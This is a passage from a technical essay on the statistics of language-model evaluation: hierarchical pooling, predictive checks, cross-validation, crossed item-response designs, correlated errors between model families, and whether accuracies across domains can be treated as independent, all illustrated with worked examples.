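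HalfNormal(0.1) fails this check for coding and reasoning. Under this prior, the true accuracies differ by less than 8 points in 95% of simulated pairs of domains. A gap as large as Claude's 1.78 logits would appear in fewer than one in a million pairs, compared with about 15% of pairs if the scale were 1. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, and this one takes a few lines of code.

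In a posterior predictive check, the analyst instead simulates new data sets from the fitted model's posterior draws and compares them with the real data on some feature that matters. In the GAIA data, for example, language models made about ten attempts at each of 165 tasks, and on most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. If a language model had a 50% chance of success on every task, ten attempts would all give the same result on only one task in 512. A statistical model with too little variation between tasks would produce far too few tasks with uniform results, and the analyst would see the problem even if the average accuracy was right.

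Luettgau and colleagues did not report posterior predictive checks, but they compared three models of these data. A beta-binomial model, which allows extra variation in success rates, fitted best. It included an effect of reasoning effort, and they take its advantage over a binomial model without that effect as evidence that effort matters. But the extra variation could also explain the better fit. The relevant comparison is between their two binomial models, one with reasoning effort and one without.

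### Predicting answers the model has not seen

Their comparison used WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, which estimates how well a model would predict new data. It takes the fit to the observed data and subtracts a penalty for the effective number of parameters. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the same thing more directly. It removes each observation in turn, fits the model to the rest, and records the log probability the model gives to the removed observation. The score is the sum of these values, and higher is better. Software usually approximates it from a single fit by reweighting the posterior draws.

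Analysts need to choose what to leave out. If they remove one answer, the other answers from the same subdomain remain, so the score measures how well the model predicts further items in subdomains it has already seen. A claim about new subdomains requires removing a whole subdomain and predicting its accuracy from the others. (If the data consist of one total per subdomain, leaving out one observation already does this. The approximations then become unreliable, and it is safer to refit the model.)

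The HalfNormal(0.1) model fails this stricter test in the two-domain example. Fitted to the coding items alone, it predicts with 95% probability that accuracy in another domain lies between about 39% and 55%, but the reasoning accuracy was 84%. With a scale of 1, the interval is about 4% to 95%, which contains 84% but is so wide that it is almost useless. Two domains provide too little data for a precise prediction about a third, so any precision has to come from the prior.

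Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used leave-one-out cross-validation to compare statistical models with and without partial pooling. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on five laboratory tasks, then fitted four statistical models to the 765 successes and failures. Two had effects for the tasks only, and two also allowed for differences in skill between participants. Each pair had one version with separate estimates for every task and one with partial pooling across tasks.

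| Model | Across tasks | Leave-one-out score | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | Separate | −364.9 | 10.0 |
| Tasks only | Partially pooled | −362.7 | 7.2 |
| Tasks and participants | Separate | −310.8 | 97.9 |
| Tasks and participants | Partially pooled | −309.0 | 94.4 |

The simplest model has a baseline and an effect of language model access for each task, making ten parameters in total. Pooling reduced the effective number of parameters to 7.2, because the tasks' estimates could no longer vary independently. It improved the score by only about 2 points, whereas allowing for participants' skill improved it by 54. Over 765 outcomes, the improvement from pooling raises the typical probability given to an outcome by less than 0.3%, compared with about 7% for participants' skill. Each score has a standard error of about 16, but this does not apply to the differences between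 scores, because all four models predict the same outcomes. Hong and colleagues do not report standard errors for the differences.

The pooled model with participant effects had the best score and was chosen. This choice had little effect on the average across tasks but changed the estimates for individual tasks. Leave-one-out cross-validation therefore only weakly supports pooling here, and the case for it must rest mainly on the similarity of the tasks.

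Hong and colleagues also used this model to predict that, on a new task of the same kind, language model access would multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their cross-validation does not test this prediction, because it left out one participant's result on a task but kept other participants' results on the same task. A direct test would leave out each of the five tasks in turn and predict it from the other four, but this would give only five predictions to check.

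## Pooling across models that answer the same questions

Two domains, or five laboratory tasks, are too few to predict performance on another. But evaluators usually have results from many models, and these show how hard each domain is. In crossed data, every model answers the same items. A hard item is then hard for most models, and a hard domain lowers most of their scores. A crossed design gives domains and items effects that all the models share:

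logit(p) = model + domain + model×domain + item

Here p is the probability that one model gets one item right. The equation omits a common average, and each kind of effect varies around zero with its own spread.

- **Model:** one model's overall level, which affects its answers in every domain.
- **Domain:** how easy or hard a domain such as coding is for all the models.
- **Model×domain:** one model's particular strength or weakness in one domain, beyond what its overall level and the domain's difficulty predict.
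- **Item:** how easy one item is, for every model that answers it.

The nested HiBayES equation lacks the shared domain and item terms, so if 19 of 20 models do badly at coding, it represents this as 19 separate weaknesses. Those 19 models' results affect the twentieth model only by raising the estimate of τ_dom, which weakens the pooling of its coding score. An analyst could add the shared terms to a HiBayES model, but Luettgau and colleagues leave them out of their comparison of two models.

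### A new model with ten coding items

Suppose 20 earlier models have each answered thousands of items, with average accuracies of 85% in reasoning and 50% in coding. A new model gets 90% of 3,000 reasoning items right. It has attempted only ten coding items and solved eight.

The calculation uses a spread of 1.3 on the logit scale for the domain effects that models share and 0.4 for the model×domain effects. These values are roughly based on estimates from a crossed model that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fitted to agent benchmarks. The published estimates are larger because they describe single tasks, and averaging over easy and hard tasks compresses the differences between accuracies. As before, the calculation treats the logits of observed shares as normally distributed and puts a flat prior on the new model's overall level.

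1. In the nested design, all variation between domains belongs to the individual model, so τ_dom is √(1.3² + 0.4²), or 1.36. The reasoning score predicts a coding accuracy of 90%, with a variance of 2 × 1.36² = 3.7.
2. In the crossed design, the earlier models show that coding is 1.73 logits harder than reasoning. Subtracting this from the new model's reasoning logit gives a predicted coding accuracy of 61%. The variance is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, plus 0.02 because 20 models don't determine the average gap exactly.
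3. The score of eight out of ten has a variance of 0.63. Its weight is 3.7/(3.7 + 0.63), or 85%, in the nested design and 0.34/(0.34 + 0.63), or 35%, in the crossed design.

| Design | Prediction before any coding items | Estimate after 8 of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | – | 80% | 46% to 95% |
| Nested | 90% (17% to 99.7%) | 82% | 52% to 95% |
| Crossed | 61% (34% to 83%) | 69% | 47% to 85% |

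The nested design pulls the raw coding score up toward the new model's reasoning accuracy, even if every earlier model scored much lower on coding than on reasoning. The crossed design pulls it down, because a model with this reasoning score would normally have a lower coding score.

The item term can change the estimate again. If the earlier models averaged 65% on these ten items but 50% on coding as a whole, the new model was tested on an easy set, and the crossed estimate falls to about 64%. Kawano and colleagues made the same kind of correction with historical difficulty.

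Twenty models are enough to estimate the easiness of a medium-difficulty item to within about half a logit, which is useful when items differ as much as the agent tasks do (standard deviation 2.4). *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this precision depends on the number of distinct models. Asking one model the same question many times reduces the noise in its answers but adds no independent test-takers.

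### Comparing models on the same items

For two models' scores A and B on the same items, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

The items' shared difficulty usually makes the covariance positive, which makes the difference more precise.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured how much question effects improve precision when comparing six small open models on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two models was 1.57 percentage points with an effect for each of the 14 subjects but none for individual questions. Adding a question effect reduced it to 1.30 points. Reaching the same precision without the question effect would take about 46% more questions. The subject effect alone helped little, probably because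 most of the variation in difficulty is between questions in the same subject.

The ranking remained uncertain despite the greater precision, because all six accuracies lay between 24% and 29%. Five of the 15 pairs of language models differed significantly in ordinary paired tests. Only three did after a Bonferroni correction, and the model with question effects confirmed two of those three.

The vitals R package for evaluating language models includes a smaller worked example from tidyverse. Three models each answered 25 questions about R three times, and a grader marked each answer incorrect, partly correct or correct. When the analysis used one attempt per question, the standard error of Claude 4 Sonnet's advantage over GPT-4.1 was 0.52 logits. Using all three attempts and adding a question effect reduced it to 0.39, but there was still no clear difference between the models.

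The analysis may overstate this added precision. It has no model×item effect, so if a model fails the same question three times for the same reason, it counts the failures as three separate pieces of evidence about the model. Hardy and colleagues include such an effect and estimate its standard deviation at 0.88 logits, larger than the 0.78 they estimate for overall differences between models.

Without the domain terms, the crossed equation becomes the Rasch model from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. It sets the logit equal to a model's ability plus an item's easiness. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fit a Bayesian version to a mathematics contest and an agent benchmark, and find that it fits much better when it allows for extra variation between runs. A two-parameter version also lets some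 items separate strong and weak models more sharply than others. In both versions, the model with the higher ability is more likely to succeed on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, show that this can be too simple. Among the 1,348 models they compared on 5,761 items, two differed by only seven correct answers, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. They therefore add an interaction between models and items. Such interactions need not reflect skill. In a navigation task, for example, the items split into two groups by whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no".

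### How much do models have in common?

Sharing information across models helps most when tasks differ greatly in difficulty and the model×domain effects are small. Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in 29,923 attempts by 54 models at 1,117 tasks from nine agent benchmarks. The table gives their estimates in logits.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 |
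| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Model×task | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Model×benchmark | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 |

Their analysis also includes effects for the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. A model can do well on a benchmark partly because the scaffold suits it, so a gap between two models may disappear with a different scaffold.

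Only 182 of the 486 model-benchmark pairs have results. A model's plain average therefore depends on which benchmarks it was run on, while the crossed model adjusts for benchmark difficulty. Hardy and colleagues compared both kinds of ranking with rankings from four outside benchmarks. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is unrelated to the spread τ) averaged 0.79 for the crossed model and 0.46 for plain averages. The crossed model did better on all four benchmarks, but each shared only 6 to 20 models with the main data, and no single comparison was statistically conclusive.

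In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) studied differences between languages in the same way. They ran seven open-weight models, with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. They analysed the nine benchmarks of knowledge and understanding separately from the six of reasoning. Their data are average scores for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so the analysis has no item effects and uses percentage points instead of logits.

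The seven models largely agreed about which languages were hard. Their median agreement across benchmarks was about 0.75, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It is therefore reasonable to use a language effect that all the models share. After allowing for model and benchmark, accuracy typically varied between languages by 8 points on understanding and 9 on reasoning. Known features of the languages, including their script, family and amount of online text, explained 79% of this variance for understanding and 92% for reasoning.

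Uppadhyay and colleagues then added interactions and two features specific to each pairing of model and language. One was the similarity between a model's internal representations of that language and of English. A one-standard-deviation increase in this similarity was associated with accuracy 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. The table shows the main sources of the remaining variation, with their shares of the total variance in brackets.

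| Source of variation | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 14.9 points (66.7%) | 5.7 points (12.7%) |
| Model×benchmark | 6.1 points (13.6%) | 11.9 points (46.3%) |
| Model×language | 4.4 points (6.9%) | 5.3 points (9.4%) |
| Benchmark×language | 3.1 points (3.6%) | 3.6 points (4.3%) |
| Language, after its features | 1.7 points (1.5%) | 1.8 points (1.4%) |

A model that does well on one understanding benchmark tends to do well on the others, so its results on those predict well how it will do on a benchmark with few items. On reasoning benchmarks, the model×benchmark effects are twice as large as the overall differences between models. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single score for multilingual reasoning is misleading and that evaluators should report each benchmark separately. The model×language effects are modest in both analyses, so an evaluator can predict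 fairly well how a model will score in a language it hasn't been tested in, using its scores in other languages and other models' scores in that language.

Seven models give only a rough estimate of how much models vary. By the calculation in the previous section, an observed standard deviation of 14.9 points across seven models is compatible with a true value from about 10 to 33 points. The shares of variance also depend on which models the researchers chose. The share between models is larger when very small models are tested beside very large ones than when the models are similar.

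### Related models make related mistakes

The seven models in *DEPART* come from four developers. A crossed design normally treats models as exchangeable and draws their effects independently, but two models from one developer often share training data and methods. If this shared training makes both unusually weak at coding, their results provide less evidence about how difficult coding is than results from two unrelated models would.

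The item effect already accounts for shared difficulty, so models can fail the same hard items without violating the assumption. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation may come from questions whose outcomes surprised everyone. The assumption fails if models still make the same mistakes after an adjustment for difficulty.

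In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models from six families and 1,000 biology and psychology questions. They repeated the following steps for every pair of models.

1. Measure each question's difficulty by the share of the other 16 models that failed it.
2. Estimate each model's probability of failure at that difficulty with a logistic regression.
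3. Multiply the two probabilities to get the expected rate of joint failure if the models are independent.
4. Subtract this from the actual joint failures, giving more weight to easy questions.
5. Compare the result with simulated pairs of independent models, and correct for the number of pairs.

They found strong dependence within families, such as among the Llama models, and some dependence across families. They also tested whether models chose the same wrong option more often than its general popularity would predict, and found links between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results may overstate the dependence somewhat, because the failure rate of 16 models is a noisy measure of difficulty. A question can also be hard for one group of models and easy for another.

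In earlier work, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as capability rose. Adding leading models to an evaluation may therefore provide less new information than if their errors were independent.

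The usual remedy is to add a family level. An analyst splits each model×domain effect into a part shared by the whole family and a part specific to the individual model, and can split the overall model effects the same way. A family×item effect allows for shared mistakes on particular items. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses the same approach for human languages, which resemble each other when they share an ancestor. Adding family effects there greatly improved the fit. *AI Cartography* (2026) includes an effect for each language model's contributor, the person or organisation that provided it.

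In the coding example, suppose half the variance of the model×domain effects comes from differences between families, and all 20 earlier models come from one developer. Before the new model attempts any coding items, the crossed design without families predicts an accuracy between 34% and 83%. Adding family effects narrows this range to 42% to 78% if the new model comes from the same developer. If it comes from a different developer, the range widens to 29% to 86%, because even 20 related models provide little information about how coding affects another family's accuracy.

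Family effects are hard to estimate with few developers, so the prior on their spread matters. Developer names are also an imperfect guide to relatedness, because one company can train a model on the outputs of another company's model, which makes the two more alike.

### Can old models predict a much stronger one?

The crossed estimate assumes that the gap between coding and reasoning is about as large for the new model as for earlier ones. If its developer trained it heavily on code and its true coding accuracy were 90%, it would solve nine of ten items on average. The crossed design would pull a score of nine toward the older models' results, giving an estimate of just over 70% and hiding most of the improvement.

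*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) used weaker models' results on seven datasets to predict the scores of the strongest 30% of models from a tenth of the questions. A plain score on randomly chosen questions was more accurate than all but one of the prediction methods, and it beat a method based on item response theory. The exception corrects its predictions using the new model's own answers, and its advantage over the plain score was within the margin of error. These methods predict scores on a fixed benchmark and differ from the crossed model above, but both assume that patterns among old models will hold for new ones.

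Results from the new model can reduce this problem. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted benchmark scores for 27 models, using only scores from earlier models and one, five or ten of each model's own scores. A few scores from the new model improved predictions more than a longer history of old models did. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that prediction errors varied substantially between release periods and were higher for reasoning models. However, one of its methods, in which a language model compares pairs of transcripts, generalized to more capable models.

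Old models also provide little information about items that none of them solved. Twenty failures show that an item is hard, but the item could be slightly or far beyond those models' abilities. The prior then largely determines the item's estimated difficulty and any prediction of a stronger model's chance of solving it.

An evaluator can check how well older models predict a new one by hiding the most recent model's results, predicting them from the earlier models' results, and repeating this for several releases. If the actual results fall outside the prediction intervals too often, the model×domain spread for new models should be wider. In the coding example, doubling that spread from 0.4 to 0.8 for the new model raises the weight on its own ten items from 35% to about 67% and raises its estimated accuracy from 69% to 75%.

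## Are a model's accuracies in different domains independent?

The crossed model lets a new language model's reasoning score change the estimate of its coding accuracy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rule this out in HIP-LLM, a method that combines beta-binomial models with usage weights and ranges of priors. HIP-LLM gives each domain its own mean μ and prior strength ν, so Python results affect the estimate for C++, which is also in the coding domain, but coding results do not affect the estimate for law.

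### The argument for separate domains

Their reason is that coding depends on formal reasoning and handling syntax, while law depends on understanding narratives and interpreting norms. They argue that a model learns these skills from largely separate training data, so "failures in one domain provide little information about failures in the other". But Python and C++ rely on shared skills, so a failure in one is evidence about the other.

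The independence assumption means that learning a model's accuracy in coding would not change what an assessor expects of its accuracy in law. It describes the assessor's beliefs, because any one model has a single fixed accuracy in each domain, and two fixed numbers can't be correlated. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept that the real dependencies are more complex, and they let users define their own domains. Someone who thinks two domains are related can make them subdomains of a new, broader domain.

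This works well for two domains without subdomains of their own. But suppose coding consists of Python and C++, and law consists of contracts and torts. HIP-LLM has only one level of groups inside a domain. If coding and law are the groups at that level, the model has to merge Python and C++ into one coding accuracy. If all four subjects go at that level instead, Python results affect the estimate for torts as much as they affect the estimate for C++. Modeling similarity both within and between coding and law requires an extra level.

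Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe HiBayES as another method with independent domains, but its equations draw the domain effects from a shared distribution whose mean is estimated partly from the data. Luettgau and colleagues, who developed HiBayES, also criticise analyses that ignore correlations between domains. In HiBayES, domains are independent only if the language model's overall level is already known, which may explain the misreading.

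The HiBayES priors imply a very strong correlation. In the first application, the overall level has a prior variance of 1.25 on the logit scale, and the domains vary around it with an expected variance of 0.01. The prior correlation between the coding and reasoning logits is therefore 1.25/1.26, or about 0.99, whereas HIP-LLM sets it to zero. The same narrow prior on variation between domains pooled two 20-item domains almost completely in the earlier calculation.

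### Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the study of such correlations back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single general factor affected performance on all the tests. Early factor analyses of language models found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one, which explained about 66% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

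The broadest recent data set comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They describe each model m with one capability number C, and each benchmark b with a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. If one number per model predicts the scores well, the benchmarks must rank the models in much the same order.

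Other researchers looked for common factors directly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, which separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how this method carries over from psychology by treating models as respondents and tasks as test items. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho works, also used it in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

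Their percentages are not directly comparable because they depend partly on the number of benchmarks, K. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would explain (1 + (K−1)r)/K of the variance, which is 20% for five uncorrelated benchmarks. The last column of the table converts each result into a rough correlation between two benchmarks.

| Source | Data | Variance explained | Rough correlation |
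|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 71% on average, by one number per model | 0.7 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75%, by one factor | 0.75 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90%, by the first component | 0.88 |
| Krakauer, without the trend over time | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 77%, by the first component | 0.71 |
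| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks since 2023 | About half, by the first component | 0.5 |

The figure for Ho and colleagues covers benchmarks with more than 25 scores. For those with more than 40, it rises to 81%.

Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks of the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. The agent data of Hardy and colleagues give a similar correlation. In a crossed model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the share of the variance between models that comes from differences in their overall level. Hardy and colleagues' standard deviations are 0.78 for models and 0.52 for model×benchmark effects, so the correlation is 0.78²/(0.78² + 0.52²), or 0.69.

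So a correlation of zero between domains looks wrong for models in general, but several of these figures are probably too high. One reason, as Epoch AI points out, is that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a data set with old and new models will show high correlations even between tasks that have little in common. When Krakauer removed a linear trend in release date, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Ho and colleagues fitted their model to the same scores that it then predicts. In its component analysis, Epoch AI filled the gaps in the table with averages from the five most similar models, which tends to make the scores look more regular than they are. The benchmarks also mostly test mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge, so they provide little direct evidence about law.

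### Some models have uneven profiles

A single capability number misses some clear differences between developers. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI found the same contrast in its second component, which it named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The component was only borderline significant, but it is consistent with Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

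Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. Among models released from September 2024 on, the first component explained only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks, compared with 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024. But there were only four newer models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change. Krakauer also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because when the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as here, what remains of each model's scores has to add up to about zero. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, even if the remainders are pure noise.

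Correlations also differ between kinds of task. The variance shares that Uppadhyay and colleagues report for seven multilingual models imply a correlation of about 0.83 between two benchmarks of knowledge and understanding, but about 0.22 between two reasoning benchmarks. Estimates from seven models are very rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that no single correlation suits every pair of domains.

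### What a coding score says about law

All these correlations describe populations of models, but an assessor usually has only one model to judge. Its coding and law accuracies make a single data point, which isn't enough to estimate a correlation. The assessor has to treat the model as a new member of a population that others have measured. A high coding score then suggests that the model is one of the stronger members, which raises its expected accuracy in law.

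Accuracies in coding and law can be correlated even if the two domains have no skills in common. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on very different tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. In the contingent world, a strong coding score is evidence of a recent model from a well-funded developer, who has probably worked on law too. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues could therefore be right that the skills are separate but wrong to conclude that the accuracies are independent.

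Assuming independence is more reasonable when the assessor already knows a lot about the model. Suppose that, across all models, overall accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 12 points, and accuracy in each domain varies around that overall level with a standard deviation of 6 points. The correlation between two domains is then 12²/(12² + 6²), or 0.8. Among the leading models of a single year, overall accuracy might vary by only 4 points. If the domain variation stays the same, the correlation falls to 4²/(4² + 6²), or 0.31. An assessor who knows that the model belongs to this group therefore learns much less about its accuracy in law from its coding score.

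Model size can have the same effect as release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. If so, including size as a predictor should make the remaining domain effects closer to independent.

The correlation between domains across models also doesn't reliably predict the effects of changing one model. Fine-tuning a model on code might raise its coding accuracy by ten points without changing its accuracy in law. Applying the correlation to the new coding score would then wrongly predict an improvement in law.

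### With enough items, the assumption hardly matters

Suppose earlier models averaged 70% in both coding and law, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each. A new model's coding accuracy is 80%, measured on so many items that its sampling error is negligible. If ρ is the correlation between the domains and all the distributions are roughly normal, the assessor should expect a law accuracy of

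70 + ρ × 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − ρ²)

This is 70%, plus or minus 10 points, if the domains are independent, and 78%, plus or minus 6 points, if their correlation is 0.8. The model then answers some law items and gets 70% of them right. The table shows the resulting estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Law items | Independent domains | Correlation of 0.8 |
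|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% (10.0) | 78.0% (6.0) |
| 10 | 70.0% (8.2) | 76.8% (5.5) |
| 100 | 70.0% (4.2) | 72.9% (3.6) |
| 1,000 | 70.0% (1.4) | 70.4% (1.4) |

With ten items, the two assumptions give estimates almost seven points apart. With 1,000 items, the estimates differ by less than half a point, because they depend almost entirely on the law results.

A simulation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues shows the same convergence. They compared several methods on four subdomains with a known overall accuracy of 58.6%. With 1,000 to 10,000 items per subdomain and the correct usage weights, a model with no pooling estimated 59.28% and HiBayES estimated 59.29%. With 100 to 1,000 items, the estimates were 57.8% and 57.5%, and both had 90% intervals almost six percentage points wide. Even the smaller samples are large by the standards of agent benchmarks, so the simulation does not test the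 independence assumption at the sample sizes where it would matter.

### The uncertainty of an overall score

Independence also affects how precise an overall score appears. HIP-LLM calculates a posterior for each domain separately and combines them as independent quantities. For two domains with equal weights and a standard deviation of 0.05 each, the variance of the overall accuracy is

(0.05² + 0.05² + 2ρ × 0.05²)/4

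The standard deviation is 0.035 if the correlation ρ is zero and 0.047, a third larger, if ρ is 0.8. The gap grows with more domains because independent errors mostly cancel in an average, while errors in the same direction do not. With ten equally weighted domains, the standard deviation is 0.016 if ρ is zero and 0.045 if ρ is 0.8.

The ρ in this formula is the correlation that remains after the assessor has seen the results. It can be much lower than the correlation across models, because each domain's own items reduce the uncertainty that the domains share. The next table uses the same population as before, with a correlation of 0.8 across models. This time the new model answers the same number of items in both domains and has an accuracy near 70%.

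| Items in each domain | Remaining correlation | Overall standard deviation, assuming independence | Overall standard deviation, with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 7.1 points | 9.5 points |
| 10 | 0.68 | 5.8 points | 7.0 points |
| 100 | 0.29 | 2.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |

An assessor who assumes independence reports an interval about 17% too narrow when there are ten items per domain, but the error is negligible at 100 items.

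Unpooled scores do not have this problem. The formula for weighted averages in the opening section requires only that sampling errors in different domains are independent, which is reasonable when the domains use different items. The formula holds whether or not models that are good at coding also tend to be good at law.

### Estimating the correlation instead of assuming it

An analyst with results from many models can estimate how closely the domains are related. One option is to give each model an effect for each domain and draw these effects jointly from a multivariate normal distribution. This distribution has a standard deviation for each domain and a matrix of correlations between domains. If the correlation between two domains is zero, they are independent, and if it is close to one, a model's strength in one domain almost fully predicts its strength in the other.

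A common prior for the correlation matrix is the LKJ prior, whose density is proportional to the matrix's determinant raised to the power η − 1. For two domains this is (1 − ρ²)^(η−1). At η = 1 all correlations are equally likely, while larger values of η favour correlations near zero. With few models, choosing a large η is therefore close to assuming independence, as HIP-LLM does. Given the evidence from benchmarks, a prior centred on a positive correlation is easier to defend.

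The number of models matters more here than the number of items. If the observed correlation between two domains is 0.7 and sampling error within each domain is negligible, the usual 95% confidence interval is as follows.

| Number of models | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

Epoch AI accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, so some of its individual correlations are nearly uninformative, even if the median over many pairs is more reliable. The intervals are also valid only for unrelated models, so they are too narrow if several models come from one family. The number of correlations grows quickly, from one for two domains to 78 for 13 domains and 703 for 38 benchmarks.

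A latent factor model reduces that number. It explains each model's accuracies with a few underlying abilities:

logit(θ_md) = easiness_d + λ_d1·f_m1 + λ_d2·f_m2 + … + ε_md

Here f_m1 and f_m2 are model m's abilities, which apply to every domain. The loadings λ measure how much each ability matters in domain d, and ε is the effect specific to that model in that domain. Two domains are strongly correlated if they have large loadings on the same ability. With one factor, 38 benchmarks need 38 loadings instead of 703 correlations. If all the loadings are equal, the factor model reduces to the crossed model, in which every pair of domains has the same covariance.

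A few factors seem to be enough to describe most of the variation in models' results across domains. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that two dimensions describe most of the structure in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) used pairwise comparisons between models in several task categories, and three components captured about 95% of the squared size of the estimates. The paper repeated the analysis 500 times with only 20% of the data. Its best three-component method gave narrower intervals than estimating each category separately, with coverage closer to the intended 95%. This method introduced a small error because three components do not reproduce every category exactly.

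To predict a new model's missing scores, the analyst estimates the correlations or loadings from other models and combines them with the new model's few available scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) sets up its tests this way, revealing a held-out model's scores on up to 15 benchmarks and predicting the rest. Kearns adds model size to the factor model, so that size affects the abilities, which in turn affect the scores. This version predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method, which extracts abilities from benchmark scores by principal component analysis and ignores measurement error.

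The factors can be hard to interpret because an analyst can rotate two of them, replacing them with two mixtures of the originals, without changing the predictions. When the table of scores is sparse, quite different sets of abilities may also fit almost equally well. This matters less for predicting accuracy in law than for claiming that legal reasoning is a separate ability.

### Pooling with the wrong partners

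Both HiBayES and HIP-LLM rely on the analyst to group the subdomains, and subject labels are not always a good guide. In Krakauer's data, after removing the trend over time, GSM8K (school mathematics) correlated most strongly with HumanEval, a coding benchmark, at 0.90. MATH (competition mathematics) correlated at 0.86 with a test of graduate-level science. If an analyst put GSM8K and MATH in a mathematics domain and treated it as independent of coding, the estimate of GSM8K accuracy could not draw on HumanEval results, which predict it best. These correlations come from only 19 models, so they are a reason to doubt grouping by subject but not enough evidence to group the benchmarks by correlation instead.

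A wrong grouping does the most harm when a subdomain has few test items. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues put two reading comprehension tests, BoolQ and RACE-H, into one reasoning domain, but GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Suppose it had been given 20 RACE-H items and got 11 right. The paper's example prior is for an assessor who expects a reasoning accuracy of 80% to 90%, with a confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. With μ fixed at 0.85, the pooled estimate for RACE-H would be (11 + 25.5)/(20 + 30), or 73%, at a prior strength of 30, and 80% at a strength of 100.

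Results from other models would not have prevented this mistake, since the three other models in the test scored between 82% and 86% on RACE-H. But an evaluator can use such results to check whether a grouping works for most models. The evaluator hides one benchmark score for each earlier model, predicts it from the rest under each proposed grouping, and keeps the grouping with the smallest errors. Only more RACE-H items would correct the estimate for a model with an unusual profile like GPT-4o's.

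## Are answers within a subdomain independent?

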